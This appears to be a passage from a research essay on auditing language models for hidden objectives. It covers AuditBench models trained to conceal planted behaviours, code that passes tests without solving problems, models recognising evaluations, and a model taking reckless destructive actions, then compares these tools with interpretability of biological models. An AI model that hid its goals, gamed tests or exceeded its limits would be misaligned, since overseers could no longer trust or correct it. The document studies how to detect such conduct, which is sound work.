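| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Anthropic's auditing game used user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message, and prefilling, where the model continues an answer already begun for it. A scaffold does part of the agent's work. Here a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs PRISM-4 on all of them, and gives the agent the results.

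### Why the scaffolded tools did best

Without scaffolding, the techniques were no better than chat, mainly because the agent used them badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway, so the prefill had little effect. The scaffold adds the variety that the agent's own attempts lacked.

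Variety matters most when a behaviour appears only in special circumstances. The agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, PRISM-4 produced simulated users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how PRISM-4 treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Both models had mild concealment training.

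The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion averages very different results. On document-trained models, the tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after mild concealment training and 82.6% after strong. The four groups of models are equal in size, so its average on transcript-trained models must be about 31%. The likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will write more of them when given a raw opening line. The tool is then partly recovering the training data, much as the winning teams did in Anthropic's game, and it would be much less useful where no such documents exist.

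### Where the white-box tools helped

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. The first three were SAE features, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens shows the words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The last two were steering vectors, which the researchers added to the model's activations to push it towards honesty or disclosure.

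| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of a white-box tool on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Mild | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Strong | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Transcripts | Strong | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

The averages include honesty steering, which did badly everywhere. On document-trained models with mild concealment, it scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, 11 points above chat alone. Most of that gain came from activation oracles and the steering vector for disclosure. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

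A plausible explanation for the difference between documents and transcripts is that a document-trained model has learned sentences stating what PRISM-4 does, which a tool can turn back into words. A transcript-trained model has only learned to act in a certain way and may contain no description of its own behaviour. The disclosure rates fit this explanation. Before concealment training, all the document-trained models frequently disclosed the behaviour, while most of the transcript-trained models did not do so reliably.

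It is less clear why strong concealment training made white-box tools worse than useless. The training may have suppressed the internal traces along with the answers. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with mild concealment training, so the tools may have fitted those models better.

The example used to showcase SAEs also comes from the tuning set. It is a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with chat and SAEs. The SAEs helped because features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. It found the scepticism in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

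Still, the benchmark was not an ideal test of SAEs. Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for anything the later training added. The agent also saw only the features active on 50 fixed prompts. It could not check which features were active during a particular odd answer, which is how SAEs beat semantic search in the omelette test. The poor result therefore applies to this tool as the researchers built it, and somebody should rerun the comparison with the omelette method.

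### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by giving the tool's output to a language model and asking whether that output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but still failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that the agent underuses some tools, as it did with text completion.

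Another cause is distraction. Steering towards honesty made PRISM-4 claim misbehaviour it didn't have, and the agent spent its limited time investigating these false claims. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

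The agent can also have good evidence and fail to interpret it. One planted behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The connection is easy to see for someone who already knows the answer, but the agent has to find the answer among all the things that could be wrong with a model.

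The researchers acknowledge that a more capable agent might close much of the gap. The gap also matters for biological results, which mostly show that a tool's output matches a known annotation. This corresponds to checking a tool's output in AuditBench without the agent.

### What the benchmark cannot measure

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives a catch rate but no false alarm rate, and a developer needs both to interpret a clean audit. The agent gets ten guesses, with no penalty for nine wrong ones. Adding models without planted behaviours and penalising wrong guesses would be a fairly easy improvement, though those models would need checking too, because Llama has quirks that the researchers didn't plant.

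The planted behaviours also belong to PRISM-4, a character the model plays when instructed to. The earlier worry that deception research mistakes role-play for dishonesty applies here in a milder form, because a tool could succeed by finding what the model has learned about a fictional assistant. Most of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals. Anthropic's game used only one model, but there was better evidence that this model was pursuing a goal.

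### Traces that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, some their own and some other people's, each trained on one narrow subject, as models are when researchers plant a behaviour. They found that the subject can be read from a model's activations even when the input has nothing to do with it.

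They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the model before and after the narrow training. At each of the first five positions $j$, they took the difference between the activations in the middle layer and averaged it over the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{i} \left( h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j} \right)$$

This average was easy to interpret even though the web text is about everything, which suggests that narrow training changed the model even where its subject doesn't come up. One method lists the words that $\bar{\delta}_j$ most resembles. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also added a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to the activations while the model wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking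 responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the heading of a cake recipe.

They then gave this material to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the narrow training had been about. A language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject.

| Agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
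|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

White-box auditing does very well in the table, but the researchers found few or no such traces after the general training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and weaker ones after training on a moderately narrow domain. If accidental goals arise during broad training, as developers fear, a white-box tool could do very well on planted goals and still miss the accidental ones.

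The researchers also tested why the traces appear. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar{\delta}$. They replaced the activations with

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{after}} - P\left(h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}}\right)$$

which undoes the change in that one direction and leaves the rest. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the narrow training data. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, while the third showed no clear effect. This suggests overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its penalty by expecting cakes everywhere.

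### Making planted goals more realistic

If overfitting is the cause, the training data should be more varied. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents with false facts and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the planted objective survives. Using fewer documents also weakened both the traces and the intended effect of the training. Removing the unwanted concept during training helped only a little.

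These results may explain part of the pattern in AuditBench. Half of each transcript-trained model's data was ordinary conversation, which is close to the recommended remedy, while the document-trained models were trained only on documents about PRISM-4. White-box tools improved results on the document-trained models but not on the transcript-trained ones, as one would expect if the tools were picking up traces of narrow training. This is only an inference, because the tools didn't compare the model with its earlier version.

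Sheshadri and colleagues instead propose testing tools on models whose objectives were planted by many methods. Nobody knows which method produces objectives most like those a future model might acquire by accident, and they warn that a benchmark that uses only one method can create false confidence.

The objection is a reason to discount white-box successes on planted goals, but white-box failures remain informative, since a tool that cannot find a goal despite the extra traces is unlikely to find one without them. AuditBench also trained its models to withhold information in conversation but did nothing directly to make their activations harder to read. That should have favoured white-box tools, yet black-box tools did better. However, their lead on document-trained models also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

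### Audits of real models before release

When developers audit their own models before release, they have no planted objective to compare their findings with, so they have to confirm each finding in some other way. Anthropic describes its audits in the system cards it publishes with each model.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a new white-box tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it compresses each activation vector into a written description instead of a short list of features. One copy of the model turns the vector $x$ into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone:

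$$x \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{x}$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. It does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description might still be wrong. In the researchers' tests, though, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

In the audit, the tool identified cases where Opus 4.6 apparently represented the situation as a test without saying so in its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies independently, using other interpretability methods and changes to the prompt, among other checks. Changing the prompt is probably the better check, because two tools that read the same activations can be wrong for the same reason. Making the prompt look less like a test should change the tool's description and, if recognising the test affects the model's behaviour, that behaviour too.

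They also gave the tool to AI agents to audit a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data, which the losing team in 2025 had also lacked. This is progress on the main weakness of the earlier game, but the goal was again planted, so the objection about narrow training still applies.

Auditors can also seek confirmation by intervening on a model. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being under evaluation, as in the earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary on the website allthings.how, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the finding. As with any ablation, part of the change may come from the disruption itself. Suppressing a random direction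 by the same amount would help measure how much.

A finding about Claude Mythos 5 is harder to confirm. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, published in June 2026, that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Anyone can check the actions, but the awareness is inferred from the model's internals, and a feature for transgression, like one for deception, might only be responding to the topic of the text. To find out, a researcher could test whether the feature also responds to a transcript in which someone else takes the same action, or whether suppressing it makes the model more reckless.

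Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit with thousands of simulated scenarios as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. The company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and it acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

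Outside checks on a developer's white-box findings are rare. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated Opus 5.5 through API access over ten business days before its release. It studied how much the model might speed up AI research and states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. For now, readers rely largely on developers to confirm their own white-box findings.

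### Confirming a finding without a record

Anthropic confirmed that it had planted the goal by testing whether the model exploited flaws it had never practised on. An auditor who suspects the same goal in an ordinary model could describe a new flaw to it and see whether its behaviour changes. If a feature suggested the goal, this also tests the feature's label, because a mislabelled feature would usually lead to a wrong prediction about the model's behaviour.

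Tracing a finding to the training data, as the researchers did with the viral feature in Nucleotide Transformer, also identifies a cause, but it doesn't work for a goal that grew out of many small rewards. The auditor could still search the rewarded answers for the behaviour and check whether graders had favoured it, though this would be slower and less conclusive.

### Planted goals and biological databases

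Researchers know a planted goal exactly, but it may be unlike the goals that arise by accident. A biological database such as UniProt covers real proteins, but it has gaps and contains no information about the model, which is what an audit examines. The closest biological equivalent of a planted goal is a small network trained on simulated cells with a known mechanism, which has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

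The AuditBench figures show how much representativeness could matter. Scaffolded text completion caught about 85% of the behaviours planted through documents and about 31% of those planted through transcripts. Suppose that accidental goals come in two kinds that are as hard to catch as these. If 80% are like the document-trained ones, the tool would catch

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.31 \approx 0.74$$

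of them. If the proportions are the other way round, it would catch 42%. Nobody knows the proportions, and accidental goals may well be harder to find than either kind.

Biologists can fill a gap in a database by running an experiment, but auditors would need a set of confirmed accidental goals to learn how much planted goals differ from them. Real incidents may gradually supply some. When a model has demonstrably gone beyond its instructions, researchers know of a failure that nobody planted. They could give auditors the version of the model from before anyone noticed the failure, without telling them what happened, and see which tools find it. Such a set would be small and biased towards failures that somebody noticed, and an incident is better evidence of what the model did than of why.

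## Which methods and lessons have moved between biology and language models

Researchers who interpret biological models took most of their tools, and several warnings about those tools, from work on language models. The table lists the main cases.

| Method or warning | Where it began | Where it went | What researchers showed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Language models | ESM-2, Evo 2, Geneformer, scGPT | Many features match known biological concepts |
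| Automated labelling of features | Language models | Protein models | A labelling model needs database entries as well as the sequences |
| Circuit tracing (following how parts affect later parts) | Language models | Geneformer, scGPT | The links describe the network but predict real cells poorly |
| Measuring distances along curved representations | Language models | Evo 2, then scGPT | Distances follow the family tree of bacteria and the development of blood cells |
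| Subtracting average activations to find a concept | Language models | SAE features of Evo 2 | The search finds features for concepts chosen in advance |
| Warning that ablating one part at a time can mislead | GPT-2 | Cell models | Interactions between parts were often large |
| Warning that attention may explain little | Language models | Geneformer, scGPT | Attention links add nothing to simple facts about each gene |

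Methods and lessons that have moved from biological models to language models are much harder to find. Some ideas from the biological work could help auditors, but most resemble earlier ideas from language-model research.

### What changed on the way to biology

Goodfire trained autoencoders on Llama 3 before it worked on Evo 2, and it had to change some settings for DNA. On Evo 2, it trained both the older ReLU design and BatchTopK. The team had worried about features that fire too often but saw none during training, so it switched to BatchTopK, which had a lower training loss and features that looked equally clear.

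The researchers who trained autoencoders on Evo 2, a DNA model, found the most interesting features in layer 26 of 32, much deeper than the layers they usually read in language models. Their explanation is that a DNA model chooses between about four letters, so once it has computed the relevant pattern it needs few further layers to make a prediction, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. They also found steering considerably harder than in a language model. A method developed on Evo 2 would probably have to be tuned again for language models.

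Automated labelling needed a bigger change. A model that labels features by reading the passages where they fire would have only strings of A, C, G and T to work from, which even expert biologists can't interpret by eye. Researchers on protein models worked around this by giving the labelling model the database entries for each protein. The Evo 2 team also reversed the procedure, starting from a concept and looking for features that matched it.

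### Searching for a feature from a known concept

The team's method, contrastive feature search, begins with a concept that the model probably had to learn. Coding DNA is a good candidate, because recognising it makes the next letter easier to predict. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run a long stretch of annotated DNA, say 100,000 letters, through Evo 2 and the autoencoder. Each letter yields a list of 32,768 feature strengths.
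2. Average these lists over all the letters inside coding regions, and separately over all the letters outside them.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Keep the ten or so features with the largest differences.
5. Score these features against the annotation with F1.

If $C$ is the set of coding letters, $N$ the set of non-coding letters and $z_{ij}$ the strength of feature $j$ at letter $i$, the difference for each feature is

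$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} z_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} z_{ij}$$

The subtraction matters because the strongest features inside genes may have nothing to do with genes. Here is an example with invented strengths:

| What the feature responds to | Average inside genes | Average outside genes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Coding DNA | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
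| DNA rich in G and C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without the subtraction, the feature for bacterial DNA would rank highest only because the whole stretch came from a bacterium. The subtraction puts the coding feature first, but the feature for DNA rich in G and C also remains, since coding regions tend to contain more of these two letters. A search of this kind can therefore return a feature that only correlates with the concept. Comparing coding and non-coding stretches with the same share of G and C would remove this confounder.

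Work on language models already uses this kind of subtraction. Representation engineering relies on contrasts between two sets of inputs, as does Anthropic's work on test recognition in Sonnet 4.5. The Evo 2 team applied the idea to SAE features and could check the results against a genome annotation. It is technically possible to run the same search on a language model, with two sets of texts in place of two kinds of DNA, but no published audit appears to have taken it from the Evo 2 work.

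Subtracting an average might have helped in Anthropic's auditing game, where the features that revealed why the model added chocolate to an omelette were mixed in with features for cooking. An auditor could run the same model on ordinary omelette recipes and subtract the average feature activations from those for the chocolate omelette. Most of the cooking features would cancel, leaving the auditor fewer features to read. The auditor wouldn't need a list of possible goals, but someone would have to notice the odd behaviour first.

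Searching directly for a concept such as deception would be hard because, as Smith and colleagues describe, reliable examples are lacking. An F1 score computed with the same doubtful labels would not reveal a mistake.

### Curved representations

Goodfire's study of the family tree of species in Evo 2 used a method from research on language models. In 2025, Modell and colleagues showed that the shortest path along a curved representation in a language model tracks sensible distances between, for example, dates. Goodfire followed the same steps with species in place of dates.

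Biology supplied a much more complicated shape than the loop of a year or the line of numbers, because the family tree of species has thousands of branches. In Evo 2, a flat space of 10 dimensions accounted for about 70% of the variation between species, with extra curvature on top. Language models' representations of the calendar look similar, with ripples around a plain circle. Goodfire leaves open whether the ripples carry meaning or only help the network tell close neighbours apart.

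This result is mostly a warning for auditors, because sparse autoencoders handle curved representations poorly and Goodfire needed a good deal of manual work to find this one. If a language model became gradually more honest as it assigned a higher probability to being watched, for example, an autoencoder might split that change into several weak features, none of which would stand out in a list.

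Kendiukhov has since looked for such shapes in cell models. In scGPT he found a representation of about 8 to 10 dimensions in which a blood cell's position reflects how far it has developed from a stem cell. He then extracted the relevant attention weights as a small separate program. One of the model's 96 attention heads did nearly as well as the three he had started with. Compressing that head from 5.9 to 0.73 megabytes made it somewhat less accurate. When he removed the 64 remaining components one by one, 4 of them accounted for 66% of the total loss.

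An audit could use something like this, since a small extracted program is easier to inspect than a whole network. However, Kendiukhov, who has the most experience with the technique, sees the result as one more reason to stay away from language models. Goodfire mentions auditing in its post on the tree, but only as something that a better understanding of these representations might later make possible.

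### When the parts of a network back each other up

Kendiukhov's result on ablation has the clearest relevance to language models. The usual way to find the important parts of a network is to switch off one part at a time and rank the parts by the damage this causes. This ranking is right only if the parts don't interact.

Suppose parts A and B of a network do the same job, so performance drops by only 0.1 when one is removed but by 1.0 when both are. Part C does an unrelated job, and removing it always lowers performance by 0.2. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages the damage each part's removal adds over every possible removal order.

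| Part | Loss when removed alone | Loss when removed after its partner | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | no partner | 0.2 |

One-at-a-time ablation ranks C first, although A and B together matter five times as much as C. Shapley values rank A and B ahead of C and add up to 1.2, the loss when all three parts are removed.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* gives the size of the error in general. If $\hat{m}_i$ is the measured effect of removing part $i$ alone and $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value, then

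$$\hat{m}_i - \phi_i = -\sum_{|S| \geq 2,\; i \in S} \frac{\mu(S)}{|S|} + \varepsilon_i$$

The sum runs over all groups $S$ of two or more parts that include part $i$. The term $\mu(S)$ is the part of the loss from removing the whole group that its smaller subgroups don't account for, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. In the example, $\mu$ for A and B is $1.0 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Half of that belongs to A, so the score for A is 0.4 too low.

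The error can also go the other way. If B only passes on A's output, removing A, B, or both causes the same drop of 1.0. Then $\mu$ is $-1.0$, and each score is 0.5 too high.

Nobody can compute all of these terms in a large network, because the number of groups doubles with every added part. Kendiukhov therefore measures only the overall mismatch, the residual

$$R = TE - \sum_i \hat{m}_i$$

where $TE$ is the total effect. In the example, $R$ is $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$, or two thirds of the total. To allow for noise, he subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the absolute value of $R$ and treats the remainder as a lower bound on the interactions.

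He applied this to 16 pairs of runs on cells from three tissues. The lower bound was above zero in 10 of them, and the median was 0.725 of the total effect, a larger share than in the invented example. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The residual would also include the effect of any part he had not removed individually, so it measures interaction only if his list of parts was complete.

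He then asked how many pairwise rankings would hold up despite an error of this size. Under his mildest assumption about the error, he could certify the order of about 6.7% of pairs, which would be about 82 of the 1,225 pairs in a ranking of 50 parts. When he assumed an error at least three times as large, he could certify only about 0.3%, or about 4 pairs. The other pairs may still be in the right order, but one-at-a-time ablation can't establish that.

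Kendiukhov wrote that he had not shown the effect in GPT-2, Llama or any other language model, and that its size there was an open question.

### Later tests on language models

Interactions of this kind were already familiar in language models. In 2023 researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help write "Mary", but when the researchers removed them, other heads took over. McGrath, now at Goodfire, and colleagues named such self-repair the Hydra effect.

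Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this case in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Removing the three main heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

Their method looks for backup heads by comparing how much each head matters before and after the main heads are removed. It identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method's accuracy depended on which heads were missing. The method needs 284 evaluations, far fewer than the 10,296 possible pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. But the analyst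 must already know the main heads, which an auditor may not have found.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines activation patching, in which researchers replace the activations of one part of a network with those from another prompt. They can damage a normal run with activations from an altered prompt, or repair an altered run with activations from the normal one. If the part didn't interact with the rest of the network, both methods would give it the same score.

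Repairing one head in GPT-2 small gave a score of 2.575, and damaging it gave 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 by one test and twelfth by the other. In the same experiments, removing the 26 heads that are supposed to do the task (the circuit) lowered the model's score by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone.

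The size of the problem depended heavily on the prompts and the model. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings of heads, where 1 means they agree completely.

| Task and model | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb, with one word changed | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, with the names swapped, in GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Mary and John, with unrelated names, in GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
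| Mary and John, with unrelated names, in GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a date range with a later year, in GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

One-at-a-time scores are fairly safe when the two prompts are nearly identical, but an auditor who compares an honest answer with a dishonest one will rarely have prompts that close. No single figure describes these results, so no one could have predicted them from Kendiukhov's figure of 0.725.

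Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues also tested 129 small transformers that a program had compiled from written instructions. In 99 of them, the interactions were essentially zero. Researchers often test interpretability methods on such networks because their workings are known exactly, but one-at-a-time ablation would score well on them, which would overstate how well it works on an ordinary model. This favours testing on models trained on real data, such as Geneformer, but the problem shows up just as well in GPT-2.

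*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead author, proposes scoring sets of heads together and holding some later heads at their original values so that those heads can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary one-at-a-time scoring ranks the backup heads above the main ones, 0.74 to 0.14, while the new method ranks the main heads higher, 1.16 to 0.60.

They built a search method on this idea and tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was better than the fast approximate methods at finding heads whose removal damages one task but not the others. They claim only that it does at least as well as exact one-at-a-time patching, so allowing for interactions may not improve every ranking.

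Sycophancy is closer to what an auditor would study. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) separates several types of it in a language model and removes ten leading heads at once. For one type, the joint damage was 0.963 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone, so scoring heads individually was nearly accurate. For two other types, it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum. An auditor who finds that interactions between heads are negligible for one type of sycophancy therefore can't assume the same for another.

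These results suggest that an auditor shouldn't clear a suspicious feature just because the odd behaviour continues after the feature is ablated (switched off). The feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have taken over. If ablation stops the behaviour, that is good evidence that the feature contributes to it.

Not all of this is due to biology, though. The language-model papers start from the 2023 work on GPT-2 and from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The main text of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* doesn't mention biological foundation models, but it borrows an example from epidemiology in which alcohol appeared to cause a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

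### Averages over mixed inputs

Kendiukhov also developed a remedy that seems to have come out of biology itself. When he gave scGPT more cells, the 100 strongest attention links per gene matched fewer of the known regulatory links. Between 200 and 1,000 cells, the F1 score fell in all nine comparisons. He suspected that the larger samples mixed more types of cell. A link that exists in only one type becomes weaker in the average:

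$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

$\rho_1$ is the strength of the link in the $n_1$ cells that have it, and $N$ is the total number of cells. A link of strength 0.6 that exists in 100 of 1,000 cells has a strength of only 0.06 in the pooled data.

Kendiukhov's solution is to group similar cells, measure the links within each group and keep the highest value. On brain cells, this raised the F1 score for recovering known links by a factor of up to 1.85, and five to seven groups worked best. In simulated data, the F1 score of the pooled analysis fell from 0.850 with 200 cells to 0.514 with 1,000, while the grouped analysis stayed at 0.900 or above, but he had given it the correct groups. Randomly chosen groups did not produce this improvement.

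The evidence that the problem arises in real data is weaker. The kidney data in which he first noticed it contain 51 known links among about 3.7 million possible pairs, so every F1 score was close to zero. AUROC, which measures the whole ranking, rose from 0.86 to 0.93 with more cells, so the decline affected only the top of the list.

An auditor of a language model could face the same dilution. If a goal shapes 1 answer in 20, averaging over all prompts would shrink its effect to a twentieth of its size in those answers. Few of the generic prompts behind the SAE tool in AuditBench would have triggered an unusual behaviour. Grouping prompts by topic or type of user before averaging would be a simple precaution. The AuditBench agent did something similar when it compared how PRISM-4 treated people from different AI companies. There is no sign that this agent, or any other auditor, took the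 idea from cell models.

### Baselines and plain probes

In biology, three simple facts about a gene predicted the effects of silencing other genes better than attention links did. Language researchers had already had a similar argument about attention, and showed in 2019 that attention weights don't reliably indicate which inputs influence a model's output. Kendiukhov presents his findings as an extension of that debate.

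His tests do add a useful procedure. He removed the part of each link's strength that was predictable from the activity levels of its two genes. In K562 cells, the attention links then lost about 76% of their above-chance ability to identify known regulatory links, while simple correlations lost only about 9%. Before this correction, the two had looked about equally good. Language model researchers could likewise remove what passage length or word position predicts, and see how much of a feature's apparent meaning remains. Chen found a similar problem in language models, where one can often pass a test of feature labels by looking only at token positions.

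Plain probes have mostly done at least as well as sparse autoencoders, both on prophages in Evo 2 and in experiments on language models by Nanda's team. The team based its conclusion on language models, so the biological result could only confirm it.

These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because they provide the labelled examples a probe needs, which an auditor who doesn't know what goal to look for can't supply. Biologists could recreate the auditor's situation by hiding one type of annotation from the person studying the model, then count how often an SAE leads that person to the concept it describes. They would also need to test a simple baseline, such as clustering the raw activations.

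### What auditors have adopted

No published audit of a language model appears to have adopted a method because it had succeeded in biology. The autoencoder in AuditBench came from Goodfire's work on Llama. Researchers developed activation oracles and natural language autoencoders on language models, and judged them by whether they helped find planted behaviours. This test has weaknesses, but it is much closer to an audit than matching features to genes is, and AuditBench makes it easy to repeat. A developer who can run it therefore has little reason to wait for results from a DNA model.

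Kendiukhov's residual would be one of the easiest things to adopt. An auditor who has already removed each suspicious part separately needs only one more intervention, removing them all together, to see whether the separate scores add up. If they don't, the auditor knows that the ranking may be wrong before using it to explain the model's behaviour.

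## What commercial work on scientific models pays for

Work on biological models may help auditors even if they never use its methods, because customers and investors may pay for researchers, software and computing infrastructure that audits also need. Eric Ho made a similar argument before he co-founded Goodfire. According to a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, he wrote in December 2023 that for-profit organisations could grow much faster than non-profits and would bring new money into AI safety. He also expected startups working on short-term safety problems to end up well placed to work on long-term risks.

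Biology can help in this way only if scientific work brings in resources that interpretability would not otherwise have had, and some of those resources reach language-model safety. Goodfire is the best test of both conditions, because it works on both scientific models and language models and has announced $207 million in funding since 2024.

### Goodfire's investors and partners

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. When it raised its first $7 million in August 2024, it described tools for debugging generative models and said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. The announcement didn't mention biology.

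Goodfire had already worked on Evo 2 when it raised another 50 million dollars in April 2025, in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. The quotations in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* suggest that the backers had different reasons. An investor at Menlo spoke of helping businesses understand and control their AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making powerful AI understandable. The praise for the scientific work came from a partner, Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, who said Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from his institute's model.

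In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. Scientific discovery was now one of the two main uses the company named for its platform. The other was designing models, which includes using interpretability during training and monitoring models in use.

Goodfire's scientific partners include the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Prima Mente (with which it found the possible Alzheimer's marker) and Radical AI, which designs materials and tests them in automated laboratories. In Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* (2025), Ho called scientific models "one of our core focuses". Goodfire and Radical AI hope to extract physical and chemical principles from the models and generate materials for specific purposes. Goodfire and Mayo Clinic are working on genomics models, and hope to find new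 markers of disease and catch predictions that rest on spurious correlations.

Some of the people who vouch for this work could profit from it. According to Goodfire's announcement of their collaboration, the Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue on its non-profit mission. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so Amodei's praise comes from an investor. None of the partnership announcements discloses whether partners pay, or how much, and the Mayo Clinic's declaration suggests that a partner could also earn money from the technology.

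There is no public breakdown of Goodfire's revenue. The only prices in Contrary Research's profile are for language models. Customers paid 35 cents per million tokens to use Goodfire's tools on a small Llama model and 1.90 dollars on a large one. Contrary Research also estimates that the market for explainable AI will reach about 25 billion dollars by 2030, compared with 8 to 10 billion for drug discovery. These estimates are loose, but they give no reason to think that science is the larger business. Goodfire's work on biology may have helped it raise money by showing that its tools can find something new, but outsiders can't tell how much less it would have raised without its work on Evo 2.

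### Amodei's argument that explanations will sell

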